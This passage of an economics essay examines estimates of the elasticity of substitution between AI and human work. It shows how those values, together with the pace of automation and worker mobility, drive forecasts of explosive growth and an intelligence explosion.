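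These results favour complementarity, but the price changes behind them were tiny. In 2011–2019 the price of ICT capital in their data fell by an average of 0.6 per cent a year. Their capability-adjusted price index for leading AI models fell by 38.5 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026 (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 56 per cent). At that rate, prices fall as much in a week as ICT prices did in a year. When the researchers simulated a fall in ICT prices of 10 per cent a year, ICT's share of cost reached zero within 30 years. Firms that still use computers must spend something on them, so the fitted equations stop being valid long before prices fall as far as is forecast for AI.

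Cloud computing probably also makes the estimates too low. When a firm replaces its own servers with a cloud subscription, statisticians count the spending as an intermediate input instead of capital. The firm then appears to spend less on computing just as computing gets cheaper, which looks like strong complementarity. Adding cloud payments back noticeably raises the share of income that goes to digital capital in US industries outside software production.

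The share that goes to software, including research on software and AI, has risen sharply in the United States since 2017, while the share that goes to computers has fallen. Much of the rise took place within the software industry. Still, anyone who takes the falling share of computers as evidence that σ is below one has to explain why the software share rose.

A higher estimate comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, add AI as a separate kind of capital to a production function for the whole US economy. The function has several levels:

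| Inputs combined | σ |
|---|---|
| College-educated labour and equipment | 0.24 |
| That bundle and AI capital | 0.89 |
| The resulting bundle and other labour | 2.7 |

The elasticity of 0.89 is between AI and a bundle of skilled workers and equipment, not between AI and skilled workers alone. Within that bundle, the equipment is a strong complement to the workers. In the version of the model that Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated, people without a college degree do not interact with AI directly, so the study cannot show whether AI replaces them.

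An elasticity of 0.89 is close to one, so spending on AI capital depends little on its price. When the price of AI capital halves in the model, firms eventually hold 89 per cent more of it, and the value of their stock falls by about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.3, they would hold about 23 per cent more, and the value would fall by nearly 40 per cent.

The ceiling on output depends heavily on how far σ lies below one. After allowing for uncertainty in the values that Luduvice and Pinheiro fixed in advance, a 95 per cent confidence interval for σ runs from roughly 0.84 to 0.96. If automated work has a 34 per cent share of cost, the ceiling would be about 8 times the initial level of output at the lower end of that interval and more than 30,000 times at the upper end. At 0.89 it would be roughly 30 times, but a hundredfold increase in automated work would raise output less than fourfold.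 For a very long time, the slow response of output to more automated work would therefore limit such an economy far more than the ceiling would.

The statistical interval also leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is whether the study measures AI. Luduvice and Pinheiro constructed a quality-adjusted price index for AI chips, which fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024. But their series for AI capital was too short for the estimation, so they used investment in all computers and peripherals, including ordinary office computers, and applied the conditions specific to AI only from 2013 onwards. The measure also assigns hardware to where it is installed rather than to whoever uses it, so a heat-pump firm that pays a monthly fee for AI to write its quotes would count as having no AI capital.

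### Researchers and computing at four AI companies

AI companies were combining large amounts of computing with scarce human work well before most other firms. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how the companies' research computing per employee changed as pay changed relative to the price of computing.

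This comparison gives a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers substitutes. It implies that when computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, a company uses about 380 times as much of it per employee. Companies did buy vastly more computing as it became cheaper, but they also discovered during those years that larger models worked better. They would probably have bought much more even if its price had not fallen.

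Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best existing models. Computing became much cheaper per unit relative to researchers' pay, but the best models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

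The two estimates are more than three standard errors apart, too far for ordinary noise to explain. The standard errors, which allow for errors in the underlying data, are 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second. The result depends on what one thinks researchers need. Whitfill and Wu note that if the simpler version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed completely.

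That counts against the estimate of 2.58, but the data are even less suited to the second version. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data, and the estimate depends entirely on how quickly companies hired. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and for many years Whitfill and Wu had to infer pay from job advertisements and salary websites.

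Both versions also assume that AI did none of the research before 2025. They measure how well computing for experiments replaces human researchers, and forecasters then apply the result to AI researchers, assuming that AI and human researchers are equivalent. Neither estimate is a sensible value for the wider economy, because a heat-pump firm, for example, does nothing comparable to an experiment that needs thousands of chips.

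### The estimates side by side

The table adds the main estimates for purchased inputs from earlier sections. "Chosen" means that the modellers took the value from other research.

| Source | Pair of inputs | Horizon | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues | Japanese and other materials | Six months | 0.20 |
| Atalay | Purchases from different industries | One year | About 0; he uses 0.1 |
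| Gosselin | Purchases from different industries | One year | Median 0.42 |
| Peter and Ruane | Energy, materials and services | Seven years | 0.4 |
| Peter and Ruane | Different groups of materials | Seven years | 3.1 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks | Decades | 0.3 (chosen) |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Tasks | Decades | 0.5 (chosen) |
| *GATE* | Tasks | Long run | About 0.6 (chosen) |
| Bontadini and colleagues | All capital and labour | Averages over about nine years | 0.54 |
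| Bontadini and colleagues | ICT and labour, when ICT gets cheaper | Averages over about nine years | 0.59 |
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | Computers (standing in for AI) and a bundle of skilled labour and equipment | Long run, with AI conditions from 2013 | 0.89 |
| Whitfill and Wu | Research computing and staff | Yearly, 2014–2024 | 2.58 |
| Whitfill and Wu | Near-frontier experiments and staff | Yearly, 2014–2024 | −0.10 |
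| Barnett | Remote and in-person work | Data from 2008, including the pandemic | 12.9 |

Most of the values that involve people and machines lie between 0.3 and 0.9. These values all suggest that tasks are complements, but they imply very different ceilings on output. With automated work at 34 per cent of cost, increasing σ from 0 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 1 to 1.2 times initial output, while increasing it from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 1.9 to more than 40 times. None of the studies estimates σ nearly precisely enough for a forecast at the upper end of that range.

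### A study that would measure the missing elasticity

A forecaster needs to know how much more firms can produce with the same amount of remaining human work when AI work becomes very cheap. Researchers could measure this for one industry, such as heat-pump installation, with an experiment in a few hundred towns. They would randomly assign each town a price for AI office work, either the full price, a tenth of it or a hundredth, and keep it in place for at least three years. Every installer in a town would have to pay the same price. Otherwise, those with cheaper AI would take customers and fitters from their local competitors, and the experiment would measure competition between firms as well as substitution between tasks.

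The researchers would count finished quotes, permits and installation plans of a given quality, because the amount of computing used for each keeps changing. They would also record the hours of fitting per pump and whether a person or AI did each task. These records would let them distinguish AI replacing an office worker from additional office work saving a fitter's time. Only the saving in fitters' time would show that office work can replace fitting.

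Very large price differences would make σ easy to estimate. Suppose office work at full price makes up 10 per cent of the cost of an installation. At a hundredth of that price, its share would be about 1 per cent if σ were 0.5, 10 per cent if σ were one, and 53 per cent if σ were 1.5. After a price cut of only 10 per cent, the three shares would be 9.5, 10 and 10.5 per cent, and ordinary variation between firms could easily make the differences hard to detect.

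Measuring again after six months, one year and three years would show how much substitution depends on time to reorganise. Comparing the towns that pay a tenth of the price with those that pay a hundredth would test whether σ falls as AI work becomes abundant, which no existing estimate can show. The prices of real AI services have fallen far enough to provide similar variation, but they fell for every firm at once, so a study using them would need another reason why some firms benefited earlier.

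An estimate from one industry would not show how easily AI can substitute for human work across the whole economy, which also depends on how readily customers switch to products that need less human work. Hospitals and builders differ from each other in Gosselin's estimates, and they may differ just as much from heat-pump firms.

AI companies could randomly assign different amounts of computing to comparable research teams and record the number, size and results of each team's experiments. If a team with half the computing made nearly the same progress by running smaller experiments, that would be strong evidence against the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which only near-frontier experiments count.

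## How far forecasts of explosive growth depend on the elasticity

When σ rises from the supply-chain value of about 0.1 to 0.3 or more, the size of the effect on a forecast depends on whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and how quickly AI takes over more of those tasks.

### Output when some tasks become unlimited

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, all done by people, and AI then does a share β of them in unlimited amounts. If the displaced workers produce nothing else, output rises to

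(1/(1 − β))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its initial level. This is the ceiling formula from the first section, with β in place of the share of cost. If the displaced workers instead spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − β) times as many people as before. Output is then higher by that factor too, and rises to

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
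|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Stay idle | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 34% | Move | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 50% | Stay idle | 1.08 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | Move | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 90% | Stay idle | 1.3 | 2.7 | 10 | 32 |
| 90% | Move | 13 | 27 | 100 | 320 |

Moving all the displaced workers to the remaining tasks raises output exactly as much as increasing σ from 0 to 0.5. If AI does 90 per cent of tasks, output rises tenfold both with fixed proportions (σ = 0) and fully mobile workers, and with σ = 0.5 and no workers moving.

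Some well-known illustrations of weak links leave out the movement of displaced workers to the remaining links. Jones says in his slides that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, output would rise 2.3-fold if the displaced workers stayed idle, but 15-fold if they all moved to the other three links.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of AI making all cognitive work unlimited. They assume that this work accounts for half of labour's two-thirds share of US GDP, or a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. But they hold everything else constant, so the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing. If those people moved into the other jobs and doubled the workforce there, output would rise by 48 per cent with the existing machines and buildings. If firms also doubled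 their machines and buildings, output would reach 2.4 times its original level.

Full movement is an optimistic assumption, because an accountant who starts fitting heat pumps will be slower than an experienced fitter. If everyone who moves is half as productive as the people already there, the rise in the table falls from 13-fold to sevenfold.

### Growth while automation continues

The table gives levels of output, but explosive growth depends on how fast output rises. When automated work is unlimited and workers move freely, output is proportional to the share of tasks people still do, raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). If AI takes over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, output therefore grows at a rate of about

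x/(1 − σ)

If nobody moves, the rate is σ times as high, or σx/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.1, immobile workers reduce growth by nine-tenths.

The next table applies the exact version of the formula to a full year. Its last two columns show what fraction of the remaining human tasks AI would have to take over each year for output to grow by 30 per cent.

| σ | Growth if AI takes over 1.7% a year | 4% a year | 10% a year | Pace needed for 30% growth | Pace needed if nobody moves |
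|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 4.2% | 11% | 23% | Impossible |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 4.6% | 12% | 21% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 6.0% | 16% | 17% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 8.5% | 23% | 12% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 11% | 30% | 10% | 16% |

Even an economy with fixed proportions can grow explosively. If AI takes over 23 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year and workers move to the tasks that are left, then after ten years people do 7 per cent of the original tasks and output is almost 14 times its initial level. A near-zero elasticity of substitution rules out explosive growth only if automation is slower than that or workers cannot move.

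The formula assumes that all tasks are equally important, that displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, and that no other input, such as land or copper, runs short. It also assumes that people do not get better at the tasks they keep. Each 1 per cent of annual improvement in those tasks would add about a percentage point to growth, whatever the value of σ.

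The least realistic assumption is probably that AI work becomes unlimited as soon as AI can do a task. Jones and Tonetti point out that firms hand a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first and productivity rises only as the machine improves. AI work also has to keep up with output, so in an economy with fixed proportions that grows by 30 per cent a year, AI has to do 30 per cent more of every automated task each year. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests that this would be easy for office work. If AI also did physical tasks, the supply of robots would have to grow as fast as output too.

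### Two forecasts with the same elasticity

In Jones and Tonetti's forecasting model, new ideas make machines and people more productive and allow machines to take over more tasks. This raises output, and part of the increase pays for more research. They simulate the model with two sets of parameter values, and the elasticity σ is 0.3 in both.

The first set assumes that past trends in US private business continue, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and firms automating about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth.

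In the second set, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people and the pace of automation was about 4 per cent. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite before 2060. The two forecasts differ entirely because of how fast machines improve and take over tasks.

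Growth explodes in this model if the effect of automation outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To keep ideas growing at a steady rate, research spending has to rise by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the stock of ideas. Growth therefore speeds up by itself only if 1 per cent more ideas raises output by more than 3 per cent. Jones and Tonetti define Φ as the percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more ideas, divided by three, so growth explodes if Φ is above one. They get a Φ of 0.95 with the values for private business and 2.06 with those for computers.

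They also give an approximation that links Φ to the data:

Φ ≈ (growth of human productivity + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

The calculation assumes that human productivity grows by 0.5 per cent a year and output by 3 per cent. The next table uses the same growth rates with other values of the elasticity, σ.

| σ | Φ with the pace of private business | Φ with the pace of computers |
|---|---|---|
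| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| 0.6 | 1.58 | 3.50 |

At the computer industry's pace, growth would still explode with a supply-chain elasticity (σ) of 0.1, though later. At the pace of private business, an elasticity of 0.5 would be enough for growth to explode eventually. With σ at 0.3, halving that pace would reduce Φ to 0.57, a larger fall than lowering σ to 0.1 would cause.

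A Φ above one is a poor guide to growth over the next few decades. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, and Φ was above one, but projected output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than without the acceleration. In the March version, with σ at 0.3, the 2060 figure was 13 per cent. Other values also changed between the versions, so the change in σ explains at most part of this fairly small difference.

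The growth forecast based on computers has since risen, even though σ has fallen further. A July 2026 critique on the blog Bayesian Investor quotes a later version with a σ of 0.2 and growth of 13 per cent by 2040, compared with nearly 10 per cent in March. Jones's slides from May also show growth reaching 13 per cent. Other changes to the model must have outweighed the lower elasticity.

For the distant future, σ matters more. If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at a rate of

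Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 per cent a year. With their Φ of 0.95, this is 19 per cent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. With σ = 0.1 and a Φ of 0.80, it would be about 4 per cent.

These long-run results hold only if machines eventually take over almost every task. Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people. Growth speeds up at first but eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. With the values for private business, this future looks the same for 75 years as one in which machines end up doing everything, so a forecaster could not use growth figures from the next few decades to work out which one to expect.

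Income could still grow a lot even if some tasks always required people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 per cent of tasks in 2023. In their model, income per person would reach about 18 times its present level with σ = 0.3, and about 8 times with σ = 0.1, if machines' share of tasks rose to 97 per cent, machine work became unlimited and workers moved freely. Reaching 18 times the present level in 50 years would take growth of about 6 per cent a year.

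### Forecasts with faster automation

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity σ at 0.5 and forecast only as far as 2030. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and annual growth has risen to 15 per cent. The paper's assumptions imply that AI takes over about 14 per cent of the remaining human tasks in the last year before 2030, more than three times the rate of automation in Jones and Tonetti's computer industry.

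At that pace, the growth formula gives 35 per cent instead of 15. One reason for the gap is that AI work in the scenario cuts the cost of an automated task by only 55 per cent and needs capital, which becomes more expensive as demand rises. Another reason is that displaced workers take time to find other work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030.

A much lower σ would hardly change this scenario if there were no unemployment. In that case, the paper's equations give a rise in GDP of 43 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 40 per cent at σ = 0.1. The elasticity matters little here because AI saves only a moderate amount on each task, and displaced workers move to the tasks people still do and add to their output.

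If workers could not leave cognitive occupations, the possible rise in GDP would depend heavily on the elasticity σ. Jobs outside those occupations, such as construction and electrical work, account for about 23 per cent of initial costs. If the amount of that work stayed fixed, GDP could rise by at most 18 per cent with σ = 0.1, however plentiful everything else became. With σ = 0.5, it could reach 4.4 times its initial level. The 15 per cent growth in the scenario is therefore compatible with near-fixed proportions only if enough people change occupation within a few years.

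The forecast is probably too low for two reasons. Korinek and colleagues do not allow for rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. AI also does little to speed up innovation in their model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and a larger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. They regard this as a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

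Epoch AI's model *GATE* uses a slightly higher σ of about 0.6 and produces growth of more than 20 per cent a year when AI does 30 per cent of tasks. In the model, investment in computing determines both which tasks AI can do and how much AI work is available. At this elasticity, even unlimited AI work on 30 per cent of tasks could raise output to at most 2.4 times its initial level, assuming every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks. That is enough for about five years of 20 per cent growth, so the economy has to automate more tasks to keep growing that fast for longer.

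If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.1, automating 30 per cent of tasks would raise output by only as much as about two years of 20 per cent growth if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, and by less than three months' worth if none did. Automation would probably also slow, because investors would earn less from AI that adds little to output.

The growth formula gives a rough idea of why *GATE*'s forecast and Jones and Tonetti's slower one differ so much. If all of *GATE*'s growth came from newly automated tasks, AI would have to take over about 7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The next table varies the pace of automation and σ one at a time.

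| Human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 7% | 11% | 20% |

Using *GATE*'s elasticity in the slower forecast adds about two percentage points to growth, while using its pace of automation adds more than eight. The comparison is approximate, since output in *GATE* can also grow when more AI work goes to tasks that are already automated. But two forecasters who agreed on σ would still predict very different growth if one expected automation to continue at its historical pace and the other expected four times that pace.

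### History as a guide to the pace

Jones bases his slower forecast on a long record of inventions that did not change the growth rate. Conversable Economist quotes his observation that US income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year over the 150 years that brought electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the personal computer. Several of these inventions also automated part of the work of finding new ideas. Jones thinks AI may be just the latest invention needed to keep growth at 2 per cent, though he calls this view pessimistic.

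Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that values based on forty or more years of data leave out what people have learned about AI in the last three to five years. Coey is responding to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, and gives five ways their model could be too pessimistic.

In the model, research adds to a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, whereas companies have strong reasons to concentrate their research on the tasks that hold them back. A single stock also cannot represent AI that mainly improves AI. Allowing for targeted research and for AI that improves AI could speed up automation without any change in σ.

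Coey also doubts that ideas will remain as hard to find as they have been, since AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The slower forecast is very sensitive to this. In the model, 1 per cent more ideas raises output by nearly 2.9 per cent, just short of the 3 per cent increase in research spending needed to keep ideas growing steadily. If AI reduced the required increase from 3 to 2.8 per cent, Φ would rise above one and growth would eventually explode. But Φ was already above one in the January version, which still forecast slow growth over the following decades.

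Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number grows through investment, as a third way to perform a task. This would relieve the shortage of human labour only in tasks that digital workers can do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital can already replace people completely in automated tasks, so adding digital workers who cannot fit heat pumps would help with fitting no more than adding computers would. If they could fit pumps, for instance by controlling robots, the main change would be that AI took over human tasks sooner.

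The last criticism is more about the growth formula. Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines do a task, so a better machine never makes a person better at the same task. But AI could guide a fitter through an unfamiliar installation. If such help made people 5 per cent more productive every year in the tasks they still do, growth would be about five percentage points higher, even if σ were zero. Jones and Tonetti find almost no such improvement in past data, but few earlier machines could give a worker advice.

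Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them, and does not estimate how much they would add to growth.

Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones mainly about robots. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, expecting general-purpose robots to be able to do physical work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade. On this view, the elasticity would then no longer matter, because the remaining weak links would not be human labour but something more like limits on energy.

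Even if investment could relieve an energy shortage, the elasticity of substitution, σ, would still determine how much a shortage of energy or copper held back the rest of the economy.

The post also attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity rather than to the slow pace of automation, which it puts at about 2 per cent a year. The growth formula does not support this. At that pace, growth is about 2.5 per cent with σ = 0.2 and only about 5 per cent with σ = 0.6. Growth would reach 30 per cent only if σ were above 0.92. The post's own prediction relies on much faster automation, which would produce such growth even with a low σ.

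The evidence for that prediction is weaker for physical work than for office work. The post relies on measurements by the evaluation group METR showing AI completing longer and longer tasks, and assumes the pattern holds for physical tasks too. It argues that robot software now mostly needs more computing and data, and that the main obstacle is ordinary engineering problems with hardware. Such problems can still take years to solve, as Jones's example of self-driving cars shows. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005, more than twenty years ago.

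People outside this debate are also divided about the pace. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and found that 39 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 per cent thought it never would be.

### Explosive growth through research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating AI research from other research, as Coey suggests. Its model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

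In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of research in the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The growth formula shows why such a condition is plausible. For any σ below one, some pace of automation produces a given growth rate, provided that workers can move, and the lower σ is, the faster that pace must be. The formula does not show whether automation would be that fast. Software research can speed itself up within a few years, but the tasks that limit GDP include fitting pumps and caring for patients. Better software helps with these only if it leads to better robots or makes people more productive.

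Davidson and colleagues also use "explosive" for growth whose rate keeps rising, rather than for growth above 30 per cent a year. An economy whose growth rate rose from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent over fifty years and kept rising would meet their definition long before the rate reached 30 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. That could happen without explosive growth in output. With σ at 0.1, unlimited AI that could do only remote tasks would raise output by no more than about 60 per cent, even if every displaced worker moved to other work.

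*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI's capability and its efficiency, which helps to explain this result. In its model of AI research, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing. The paper criticises a standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher.

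In the whole economy too, automating more tasks can raise output much more than increasing the amount AI does of each automated task. Suppose AI does half of all tasks, the displaced workers have moved to the other half, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. If AI does ten times as much of each automated task as people used to do, output is 2.67 times its initial level. If AI does a thousand times as much, output is only another 1 per cent higher. Extending AI from 50 to 60 per cent of tasks, with the displaced workers moving again, raises output by more than a third.
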